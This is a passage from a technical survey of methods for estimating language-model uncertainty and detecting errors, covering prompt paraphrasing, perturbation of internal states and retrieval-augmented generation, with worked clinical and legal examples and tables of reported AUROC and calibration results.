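| Total without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.75–0.84 |

The specification part contains information that the totals lack. On naturally ambiguous questions, the totals were no better than guessing, while the specification part scored 0.60 to 0.67. Those scores are still too low for reliably judging whether a lawyer's question needs clarifying. They also depend on how well GPT-5.6 Luna guessed what a user might have meant.

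Much of the residual part may come from facts the models haven't learned. When all the models in a group lack the same fact, each can have high entropy even though their predictions agree. The formula counts this entropy as residual aleatoric uncertainty, although a model that had learned the fact would not have it. This may be why the residual part detected errors on factual questions better than the epistemic part did.

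### Asking a second model for the cause

Another approach is to examine the conflicting answers instead of reducing them to a number. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, collect ten answers to a question and ask a second model why they differ. When the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden and said he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and said he took office in July. The second model could infer from these dates that the question was unclear and the facts were not in dispute.

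The second model can also identify a fact that some answers missed. On a question about a flashlight, five answers started from electrical energy and five from chemical energy. The model's explanation was that some of them had missed that a battery stores chemical energy. A reviewer could check that statement directly, but she could not work out what to look up from an epistemic uncertainty of 0.5 bits.

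Nan and colleagues tested the diagnoses by clarifying the questions and asking them again. Uncertainty fell sharply where the second model had attributed it to an ambiguous question, but changed little where the model had attributed it to missing knowledge. The method relies on the second model having enough knowledge of the subject to explain the conflict.

### Do the parts find more errors than the total?

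Splitting uncertainty into parts is worth the extra work for deciding which claims to check only if one part finds errors better than the total does. The early studies can't settle this. Ling and colleagues tested average entropy and disagreement but not their sum, and both Hou and colleagues and Walha and colleagues used only the total to find errors.

On trivia questions answered by Phi-4, Walha and colleagues' total uncertainty scores reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for semantic entropy. But their method used up to ten clarifications written by GPT-4o, with ten answers for each, while semantic entropy used ten answers in all. Some of the improvement may come from the additional answers or from the use of GPT-4o.

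Across six combinations of models and questions, Vashurin and colleagues found an average AUROC for detecting errors of 0.75 for the residual aleatoric part, 0.77 for the total of the three parts, and 0.79 for the total without clarifications, which also took the least computation. Splitting the total into parts helped to find unclear questions but not wrong answers.

The results for self-function vectors give more support for splitting uncertainty. Chung and colleagues found that their aleatoric estimate detected LLaMA-2-7B's errors better than total entropy did on all five sets of questions. On school mathematics, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.55 for total entropy. On the other four sets the gain was less than 0.03, and on two it was 0.002 or less. They chose the method's settings by trying many combinations, which could account for gains this small.

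Splitting uncertainty with the entropy formula cannot reveal a confident error, because neither part can be larger than the total. If a model gives the same false answer with a probability of 0.99 under two different example sets, the total is 0.08 bits, so both parts are small.

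## Do answers that change with the wording of the prompt signal errors?

Prompt perturbation changes the form of a prompt but keeps its meaning, usually by paraphrasing the question. Changing the examples in a prompt or adding a clarification is different because it gives the model new information. If a question has one right answer, a reliable model should give that answer however the question is worded. If the model's answer changes with the wording, at least one of its answers is wrong. Researchers hope that rewording the prompt will reveal errors that the model repeats when given the identical question again.

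### Asking the same question in other words

The procedure has four steps. A program

1. asks a language model for several paraphrases of the question;
2. checks that each paraphrase keeps the meaning;
3. gives each version to the answering model and collects one or more answers;
4. measures how much the answers disagree.

In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is younger. GPT-3 wrongly answered "no" with a probability of 92%. It answered "yes" to two of four paraphrases and "no" to the other two, each with a probability of at least 83%. Every answer looked confident on its own, and repeating the original question would mostly have produced "no" again.

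Their main score compares the answer to the original question, y₀, with the answers to the paraphrases:

confidence = Σᵢ wᵢ × s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here s is the similarity between two answers, and the weight wᵢ is the similarity between paraphrase i and the original question. For yes-or-no answers, s is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. With equal weights, the confidence in "no" is 2/4, or 0.5. If the two paraphrases that got "no" had weights of 0.9 and the other two had weights of 0.6, the confidence would be 1.8/3, or 0.6. The weights replace the check in step 2, because a paraphrase that is less similar to the original question counts for less.

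A second version of the score averages the model's confidence in each answer instead of comparing the answers. For the Jay-Z question, the five probabilities average 0.92, so this version would miss the disagreement. Even so, neither version was better in all of Gao and colleagues' tests.

### Paraphrases, filler, system messages and temperature

A program can also change a prompt without rewording the question. It can add irrelevant tokens, such as blank lines or extra question marks, or replace the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. It can also keep the prompt the same and raise the temperature.

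Gao and colleagues tried all of these on GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two of Google's PaLM 2 models. Across four sets of questions, their method's expected calibration error was about half that of the methods they compared it with. On news summaries by GPT-3, the error was 21 percentage points, compared with 39 for repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. For each model and dataset, they used 30 labelled examples to choose the best combination of changes, which could include a higher temperature. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much paraphrasing contributes by itself.

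*Mapping from Meaning* reports a similar comparison on 1,000 questions with GPT-3.5, but measures AUROC and accuracy. The table combines both studies' findings.

| Change | Example | Calibration error (*SPUQ*) | AUROC and accuracy (*Mapping from Meaning*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Who succeeded Balfour?" for "Who came after Balfour?" | Lowest of the three prompt changes in over half the tests | Largest rise in AUROC, no loss of accuracy |
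| Irrelevant tokens | Extra question marks | Usually higher than with paraphrases | Smaller rise, no loss of accuracy |
| System message | "You are a friendly assistant" | Usually higher than with paraphrases | Smaller rise, no loss of accuracy |
| Temperature | A higher setting for every answer | Fell as temperature rose; random settings did not help | Gains came with lower accuracy |

Changing the temperature is a less reliable way to find errors than the other changes. Raising it makes a model's answers vary more whether or not the model knows the answer, which lowers all its confidence scores. If the model is overconfident, this can improve calibration without helping a reviewer find the errors. But Gao and colleagues report that their method's confidence scores also had the strongest correlation with accuracy in most tests, so the method did more than lower all the scores.

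### Variance within and between wordings

Answers can differ because the model is unsure of its answer to each wording or because different wordings lead it to different answers. The law of total variance separates these two sources of variation. Suppose someone asks a model the same question in five ways about metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid in severe kidney failure. The probabilities of "yes" are invented.

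| Wording | P(yes) | Variance within the wording, p(1 − p) | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is metformin unsafe in severe kidney failure? | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Should people with severe kidney failure avoid metformin? | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Is metformin harmful to the kidneys? | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Is severe kidney failure a reason not to give metformin? | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
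| Does severe kidney failure rule out metformin? | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.142 | 0.068 |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and

0.21 = 0.142 within wordings + 0.068 between wordings

The structure is the same as in the entropy formula.

*Mapping from Meaning* turns each free-text answer, which isn't simply 0 or 1, into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar lists. It then adds up the variances across answers at each position in the list. The total still splits exactly into variance among answers to the same wording and variance between wordings. Like the graph measures, this method lets answers count as partly similar.

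The method gives every wording of a question equal weight because it assumes all wordings are equally likely. The paper supports this with a theorem about long-run averages, but the theorem doesn't show that a model's paraphrases resemble what people type. A doctor's hurried, abbreviated question, for example, may be unlike any of the paraphrases.

### Six answers to one wording, or one answer to each of six?

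Asking more questions produces more answers, which can improve a score whether or not the wording varies. To rule this out, *Mapping from Meaning* fixes the number of answers and changes only how many wordings they come from. The researchers took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. They ran each test five times. These are the average AUROCs for GPT-3.5, using total variance as the score:

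| Total answers | Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

On TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings did better than twelve answers to a single wording. The gain on Natural Questions was smaller, about 0.03, and the score remained much weaker there. A new wording usually added more information than another answer to an existing wording, though on TriviaQA four wordings with three answers each did slightly better than six wordings with two each.

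Varying the wording also helps scores that don't use the variance formula. On TriviaQA, with six answers, using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC from 0.756 to 0.803 for semantic entropy and from 0.792 to 0.847 for EigV. A hospital or law firm that already uses one of these scores could keep it and vary the wording of the question.

*Mapping from Meaning* refers to AUROC as "calibration", but these results show only that the score ranked answers better.

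The researchers repeated the test with two versions of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters. The base model was trained only to predict text, while the chat model was also trained with reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Each model gave twelve answers per question.

| Model and questions | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
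| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Rewording hardly helped the base model but helped the chat model on both sets. The researchers suggest that later training made the chat model depend more on exact wording. That would matter in practice, since nearly everyone uses chat models, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models. The base model's scores also started higher, which left less room for improvement.

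### How much of the variance comes from the wording?

To compare the two models directly, the paper uses a prompt-sensitivity ratio:

ratio = (variance between wordings + ε) / (total variance + 2ε)

The constant ε is 0.0001 and only prevents division by zero. Without it, the ratio for the metformin questions is 0.068/0.21, or about 0.32, so wording accounts for about a third of the variance.

That calculation used exact probabilities. In practice, a program estimates them from a few answers to each wording, which inflates the ratio. Suppose the wording has no effect and every version has a 0.7 probability of "yes". With two answers to each wording, the share of yeses will still vary between wordings by chance. The average of n answers has 1/n of the variance of a single answer, so the averages of two will have a variance of about 0.105. The total variance is 0.21, so the ratio is near 0.5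 even though the model isn't sensitive to wording. With one answer to each wording, the program can't measure any variance within wordings, so the ratio is about 1 whenever the answers differ.

The paper therefore compares each ratio with 1/n. The ratios below are for Llama 2 on TriviaQA.

| Wordings × answers to each | Expected if wording has no effect | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
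| 2 × 6 | 0.167 | 0.340 | 0.380 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.250 | 0.380 | 0.407 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.333 | 0.442 | 0.463 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.535 |

The chat model's ratio is higher in every row, which is consistent with it being more sensitive to wording. But its ratio rises from 0.380 to 0.535 only because the number of answers to each wording falls. In the last row, both models' ratios are so close to the expected value that we can learn little about either model from them.

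### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old, and newer models might react less to wording. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Google's Gemma 3 models, which are also no longer at the frontier. They computed semantic entropy in three ways, changing one thing at a time:

- For wording, GPT-5 nano wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the model answered each once, always picking the most probable token.
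- For knowledge, they trained five slightly different versions of the model, and each answered the original question.
- For decoding, the procedure that picks tokens, the model answered the original question five times at a temperature of 0.7.

The table shows how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones, as AUROC.

| Questions and model | Wording | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
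| TriviaQA, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| School mathematics, Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, rewording was much more informative than repetition for the Gemma model, but slightly less informative for the Llama model. Within the Gemma family, repetition worked better for the 1-billion-parameter model, and rewording worked better for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. Neither score improved steadily with size. This is some evidence that rewording remains useful in larger models.

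The knowledge score did no better than guessing on trivia, perhaps because the five versions came from the same model and training data and so lacked the same facts.

The mathematics results look doubtful because the calibration errors range from 0.81 to 0.93. Errors that large are possible only if a score predicts hardly any failures when nearly every answer is marked wrong, or predicts failure almost every time when nearly every answer is marked right. The paper also gives two different rules for marking answers, one based on shared words and the other on entailment, so the marking may explain part of the poor result.

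Rewording can also affect conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to produce sets of possible answers and is designed to guarantee that they contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that paraphrases can change the confidence of such methods considerably. They train a small model on the language model's internal states and average its predictions over several paraphrases. If only the new questions are reworded, and not the labelled examples, the guarantee needs an extra assumption about how similar the two sets of scores are. A law firm would face the same problem if it calibrated a score on carefully written questions and its lawyers then typed their own.

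### When a paraphrase asks something else

The third metformin question isn't a true paraphrase. Doctors avoid metformin in severe kidney failure because the drug can build up in the body, not because it damages the kidneys, so "no" is a reasonable answer to that question, while "yes" is the right answer to the other four. Without the third question, the average P(yes) is 0.825, and the variance is 0.1375 within wordings and 0.007 between them. That question caused nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to wording, so a reviewer would have checked a claim the model answered fairly consistently.

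Weights based on similarity give only partial protection. "Is metformin safe in severe kidney failure?" differs from the first question by two letters but reverses the right answer. A measure that counts shared words, which worked best for Gao and colleagues when comparing answers, would give it a high weight. A better check would be to turn each question and a possible answer into a statement, then test whether the two statements entail each other. Meaning also shifts in Gao and colleagues' own paraphrases. One asks whether it is "possible" that Jay-Z will turn 60 first, and the answer could be yes even if he doesn't.

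Paraphrasing can also make an uncertainty score too low. The question "When did the team win the championship?" doesn't say which team. A model has to interpret the question to paraphrase it, and it may write the same team into every version. The answers then agree, although the original question was unclear. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by editing questions with fixed rules that don't depend on what the question means, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym, changing "who" to "which person" or adding "Hey so" at the start.

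They report that these edits detected ambiguous questions better than a model's paraphrases did. On questions about a conversation, the edits raised the AUROC to 0.62–0.65, from 0.52–0.55 for EigV on ten answers to the unchanged question. On AmbigQA, the edits improved the result for one of three models and worsened it for the other two. These figures are for detecting ambiguity and don't show whether the edits would help find false answers.

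Ou and colleagues include both unclear questions and sensitivity to wording under "input uncertainty". A reviewer should treat them separately, because the user can clarify an unclear question but can't do much about a model that gives different answers to two clear wordings of the same question.

### Stable answers can be wrong

Rewording the prompt can expose an error that depends on one phrasing, as in the Jay-Z example, but not a confident error that the model repeats under every phrasing.

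Taparia and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film. The reference answer is *The Kentuckian*. They also grouped trivia questions by whether their uncertainty scores for wording and for decoding were low, moderate or high. When both scores were high, 83% of the answers were wrong. When both were low, 17% were still wrong. A reviewer who skipped the questions with two low scores would save a lot of time but miss those errors.

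It is hard to tell how many confident errors rewording catches, because neither *SPUQ* nor *Mapping from Meaning* reports separate results for errors that a model repeats every time it gets the original question. The higher AUROCs could come mainly from better ranking of answers that already varied when the original question was repeated. A direct test would be to collect questions that the model answers with the same error every time, then count how often a paraphrase changes the answer.

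The model's answer to the original question may be correct even if one of five wordings leads it to a different answer. A high uncertainty score then leads the reviewer to check a true claim.

### The cost in model calls

A program can generate five paraphrases of a question in one request, then use six more requests to answer the original and each paraphrase. That makes seven requests, one more than asking the original question six times. The program can send all the questions at the same time to reduce the delay. Checking each paraphrase separately with a language model would add five more requests. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at about five changed prompts.

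If each claim needs its own score, an answer with 23 claims would take 161 requests, plus those needed to turn each claim into a question. *SPUQ* and *Mapping from Meaning* scored whole answers, so their results don't show how well rewording works for single claims within a long answer.

Comparing the answers also adds computation. Ou and colleagues rate *SPUQ*'s computing needs as low and EigV's as medium, although both need several answers. The difference probably comes from the entailment model that EigV uses, since they also give a low rating to a version of EigV that compares only words.

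### Disturbing the answer or the model's internal states

A program can also change part of the model's answer instead of rewording the prompt. In *Look Before You Leap*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2023) replaced one token in the answer with other likely tokens, let the model continue from each, and measured how much the continuations differed. They chose the token where the model was most uncertain, least uncertain or suddenly more uncertain.

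In a later version of the study, which includes GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues compared this score with others on eight models and four language tasks. Variation among ordinary repeated answers correlated most strongly with answer quality in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and task, and variation after changing tokens did so in 10. For some models, greater variation in news summaries went with better summaries. Huang and colleagues think these models sometimes stopped following the instruction to summarise and continued the article instead, in much the same way after every change, so the score was low when the output was poor. They advise tuning such methods for each model.

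Other methods change the numbers inside the model, which takes less computation but requires access to them. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, add noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, before the model's layers process them. They don't generate a new answer. They keep the text fixed and measure how much the probability of each token changes over 20 rounds of noise:

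sensitivity of a token = variance of ln p(token | noisy preceding text)

In one example, a model tracked football players who swap positions and wrongly placed one at "left" midfield. Adding noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. The word "At", which began a later sentence, had a lower probability, 0.252, but noise barely changed it. Flagging words by low probability would therefore have singled out the harmless "At", while flagging them by sensitivity to noise caught the mistake.

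A second version calculates the direction of change that most reduces the probability of the whole answer, then measures which tokens lose the most probability. The researchers tested both versions on mathematics and logic answers that contained at least one mistake, checking whether the first wrong sentence was among the 10% with the highest scores. The second version succeeded in 34% to 45% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 15% to 27% for scoring each sentence by its lowest token probability. On difficult science questions, it succeeded in 32% of cases for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 36% for Qwen3.5-27B. It added about 0.3 seconds to an answer that took 13 seconds to write.

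The method did much worse on facts. On biographies, its AUROC for detecting false claims was 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for a method that checks whether a claim recurs in repeated answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that factual errors arise differently from reasoning errors. Their method's scores only rank the steps within one answer, so a reviewer would need another method to choose which answers to examine.

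In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) change the model's last internal state, from which it computes token probabilities, instead of the prompt's wording. For each token in the answer, they shift this state in five steps in the direction that makes the token less likely, and record measures such as how far they must shift it before another token becomes the most probable. They then train a small classifier to predict from these measures whether the answer is correct.

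The tests used four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and exam questions from many subjects. With multiple-choice answers, the AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.83 and the calibration error was about 6 percentage points. When the models had to write out their answers, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.71. On these written answers, fine-tuning the models to judge their own answers worked better for two of the four.

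The classifier learns from answers already marked right or wrong, so its success isn't evidence that stability alone indicates truth. One of the most influential measures was the entropy of the original token probabilities, which involves no disturbance.

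## Which score finds more errors when a model answers from documents?

Many systems for doctors and lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A reviewer can score the answer by comparing its claims with the passages or by computing intrinsic scores from the model's probabilities and repeated answers. But the passages also change the intrinsic scores, because the model's probabilities depend on everything in the prompt.

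### Even irrelevant documents lower uncertainty

A model that has read that Manchester United play at Old Trafford will probably name that stadium every time it is asked where they play. This agreement is a good sign if the passage is relevant and correct. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested whether irrelevant documents also make a model's answers agree more. They used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and 3,000 questions from each of three collections. The table shows the results for one collection, PopQA, as the average EigV, which is roughly the number of different meanings among ten answers.

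| Document in the prompt | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 4.18 |
| Irrelevant, chosen by hand | 2.28 | 1.08 |
| Found by keyword search | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Relevant, chosen by hand | 1.17 | 1.08 |

Mistral's answers varied as little with an irrelevant document as with a relevant one, although irrelevant documents did not make the answers more accurate. The models may have declined to answer. In *I Don't Know* (2026), systems built on a GPT model said they didn't know in 114 of 120 runs with irrelevant passages, and systems built on a Mistral model did so in all 120. If all ten answers are refusals, they mean the same thing, so EigV is close to 1. Soudani and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly, so they would count consistent refusals as errors with very low uncertainty.

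In many cases, adding documents also made the scores worse at finding errors (their AUROC fell), except when someone had chosen a relevant document by hand.

### Five conditions for a good score

Soudani and colleagues then describe how a good score should change when a document is added to the prompt. They compare the model's answers with and without the document. The last column shows the average EigV for Llama 2 on PopQA before and after adding the document.

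| Condition | Answer | What the document does | Uncertainty should | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| 2 | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| 3 | Changes | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Fall | 4.73 → 1.11 |
| 4 | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rise | 2.56 → 1.41 |
| 5 | Stays the same | Has nothing to do with it | Stay about the same | 2.27 → 2.22 |

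Conditions 3 and 4 follow from the principle that wrong answers should get higher uncertainty than right ones. If the document is correct, the answer it supports is right and the one it contradicts is wrong. The other three conditions rest on intuition.

All seven scores tested met conditions 1 and 3, but none reliably met the other three. Conditions 1 and 3 are easy to meet, since a score that fell whenever someone added a document would meet both. Results for condition 5 were mixed. EigV hardly changed on PopQA, as it should, but rose on the other two collections.

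The test of conditions 2 and 4 is less direct than it appears in the table. In the main version, the researchers treated right answers as supported by the document and wrong answers as contradicted by it, without checking what the document says about the answer. A wrong answer that the document didn't address therefore also counted as contradicted. They got similar results when they repeated the test with an entailment model, but in that version they counted answers the document didn't address as supported.

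The conditions also assume that the document is correct and does not contradict itself. The discharge letter with the false penicillin allergy breaks this assumption. Suppose a model answers that the patient has no known allergies before seeing the letter, then answers penicillin after reading it. Condition 3 requires the model's uncertainty to fall, even though the second answer is wrong and the first could have been right.

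### Correcting an intrinsic score with a support score

To meet more of the conditions, Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty by a factor that depends on the document:

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − α) × uncertainty

α = k₁ × agreement between the two answers + k₂ × support for the old answer + k₃ × support for the new answer

Agreement and support both range from 0 to 1. The correction worked best with support scores from MiniCheck and with k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20. With these values, if the answer stays the same, full support from the document makes α 1 and lowers the uncertainty by 80%, while no support makes α 0.05 and raises the uncertainty by 15%. The correction therefore depends almost entirely on how well the document supports the new answer.

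With Llama 2, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. It raised the AUROC of EigV by 0.08 to 0.10. The study compares each score with its corrected version, so it doesn't show how well MiniCheck performs alone.

Even the corrected scores usually failed conditions 2 and 4. On PopQA, the correction raised the share of relevant cases in which EigV met condition 2 from 7% to 25%, and condition 4 from 21% to 33%. Adding a contradicting document lowered the average EigV in the table from 2.09 to 1.27, and raising 1.27 by 15% gives only 1.46, so the corrected score is still well below 2.09.

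The correction makes the uncertainty score worse when the document is wrong. The letter supports the false allergy with a score of 0.95. If the model gave a different, unsupported answer without the letter, the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 1.20 − 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.35. The uncertainty about a false claim then falls by roughly two thirds.

### When every answer uses the same wrong passage

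Repeated answers reveal little if the model reads the same misleading passages each time. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives the example of a question about which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honours. The right answer is Seti I, but the search led to Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. GPT-4o-mini answered "Ramesses II" all five times, so semantic entropy was 0. A document-grounded score could still catch the error because the retrieved passages contradicted the answer.

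Julka counted how often all five attempts at a question agreed when the answer was wrong. This happened for 59% of 280 errors with an ordinary search for similar passages, and for 42% of 339 errors with a search that follows links between people, places and things. On one set of questions, going from five attempts to twenty lowered the share of ordinary-search errors with full agreement only from 79% to 68%. Not all of these errors come from bad retrieval, since a model can also be overconfident with good passages and some reference answers are ambiguous.

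Under the second kind of search, repeated answers showed no disagreement on 141 errors. For 67 of these, nearly half, an entailment model found more contradiction than support in the passages. But scores based on repeated answers ranked errors more consistently across the question sets than document-grounded scores did. On one set, the entailment model judged every passage neutral for 74% of the answers, so those answers all got the same document-grounded score.

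The correlation between the two kinds of score was only 0.03, which suggests that they contain different information and that combining them could help.

Another option is to vary the search as well as the answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2025) does this for systems that alternate between searching and reasoning. Its method alters individual steps, so the final answers can differ because of either the retrieved passages or the model.

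### Treating supported and unsupported claims differently

A claim that comes from a passage can be wrong because the passage is wrong or because the model has misapplied it. A claim that doesn't come from a passage depends on what the model learned in training. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore use different scores for the two cases and combine them in a method called FRANQ. Every claim is either faithful or unfaithful to the passages, so the law of total probability gives

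P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

where P(unfaithful) is 1 − P(faithful). The vertical bar means "given that", so P(true | faithful) is the probability that a claim is true given that the passages support it. The formula is exact, but its inputs are estimates:

| Input | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is faithful | AlignScore | AlignScore |
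| Probability that it is true if faithful | Probability of the claim's tokens with the passages in the prompt | Semantic entropy |
| Probability that it is true if unfaithful | Probability of the same tokens without the passages | EigV |

To compute the token probability without the passages, a program gives the model only the question and the finished answer, then reads the probability of each token in the claim. The model generates no new text. If the model assigns the claim a high probability even without the passages, it probably learned the claim in training, which is some evidence that the claim is true.

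The formula treats support as a matter of degree. In one example, a passage states that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model wrote that this is the best time to harvest them. AlignScore gave that claim 0.61, since the passage doesn't quite state it. Rounding all AlignScore values to 0 or 1 lowered FRANQ's prediction rejection ratio for Llama 3B from 0.541 to 0.515 on short answers and from 0.223 to 0.180 on long ones.

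The other scores in the table were chosen partly because they worked best with Llama 3B, so the results for that model may slightly overstate how well they work.

### Turning raw scores into probabilities

The formula needs probabilities of being true, which token probability and semantic entropy don't provide. Isotonic regression converts these scores with the never-decreasing function f that minimises

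Σᵢ (f(uᵢ) − labelᵢ)²

where uᵢ is a claim's raw score, and its label is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. (Scores that rise with uncertainty must first be reversed.) Five invented claims show how it works:

| Raw score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The labels fall from 1 to 0 between the second claim and the third. Since f can't decrease, the best fit gives both claims the average of their labels, 0.5. A new claim with a raw score of 0.07 would also get 0.5. The values 0 and 1 at the ends are far too confident for a sample of five, so the method needs many more labelled claims.

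Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ without calibration and with two kinds of calibration. One fits the function for faithful claims and the function for unfaithful claims to all the labelled claims. The other, which they prefer, fits each function only to its own kind of claim. This matches the formula better, because P(true | faithful) concerns only faithful claims.

Because FRANQ adds two scores, calibrating them can change the order of claims. Calibration also reduced the expected calibration error on long answers from 0.44 to 0.03, but about 94% of the claims labelled true or false were true, so giving every claim a score of 0.94 would also have produced a very low error.

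### The four claims about the discharge letter

The table applies the formula to the claims about the discharge letter. The support scores are the same as before, and the two probabilities of truth are invented.

| Claim | Support score | True if faithful | True if unfaithful | FRANQ | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Apixaban 5 mg twice daily was started | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.93 | Yes |
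| B: Apixaban is an anticoagulant | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| C: The patient is allergic to penicillin | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.89 | No |
| D: The patient also takes warfarin | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.17 | No |

For claim B, the calculation is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.09 + 0.855 = 0.945

The support score alone would flag B, but FRANQ accepts it because the model learned this fact in training. FRANQ still flags the warfarin claim, because the letter doesn't support it and the model would have been unlikely to mention warfarin without the letter.

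The false allergy claim, C, scores 0.89 and passes. The letter supports it, so nearly all the weight falls on the probability that the claim is true if faithful, which is high because the model has just read the claim in the letter. C scores slightly below the two true claims, but a reviewer would have to check everything below 0.9 to catch it. If the model had put that probability at 0.98 instead of 0.92, C would have scored 0.95, higher than A.

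### Short answers

Fadeeva and colleagues compared FRANQ with both kinds of score on 1,000 test questions from each of four collections of short questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA. The model received five Wikipedia passages for each question, and GPT-4o compared its answer with the reference answer. The table gives the average prediction rejection ratio, where false answers count as errors whether or not the passages support them. The FRANQ result is for the preferred version, with separate calibration.

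| Score | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Falcon 3B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.454 | 0.407 | 0.256 | 0.162 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.525 | 0.519 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| Word overlap between answers | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.277 | 0.240 |
| Deg | 0.520 | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.260 |
| EigV | 0.518 | 0.489 | 0.460 | 0.260 |
| Token probability without passages | 0.247 | 0.330 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
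| AlignScore | 0.207 | 0.224 | 0.372 | 0.158 |
| FRANQ | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.477 | 0.283 |

AlignScore scored far below semantic entropy for the two Llama models (0.207 against 0.525 for the smaller one) but above it for Falcon (0.372 against 0.278). Deg and EigV did better still for Falcon, both reaching 0.46. These Falcon figures are averages, and the ranking varied between collections. AlignScore beat all the intrinsic scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but on PopQA it scored 0.262 against 0.571 for Deg.

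Semantic entropy may have done badly with Falcon because Falcon's answers were long. This version of Falcon was not trained to follow instructions, and its answers averaged 260 to 350 characters, about twice as long as Llama 3B's, although the prompt asked for a single line. Extra detail can put answers that agree on the main point into separate groups, as with the BSkyB dates, whereas Deg and EigV allow for partial similarity.

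FRANQ had the highest ratio in every column, but it beat the best intrinsic score by only about 0.01 to 0.02. It also used 200 labelled questions from each collection, which the intrinsic scores didn't need. Without calibration, it did worse than semantic entropy for three of the four models. A hospital that already computes Deg would gain little by adding AlignScore and labelled answers.

Labels alone do not explain FRANQ's results. A standard classifier trained on the same labels, using all the available scores, did worse than FRANQ for three models and slightly better for Gemma, at 0.301.

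### Long answers

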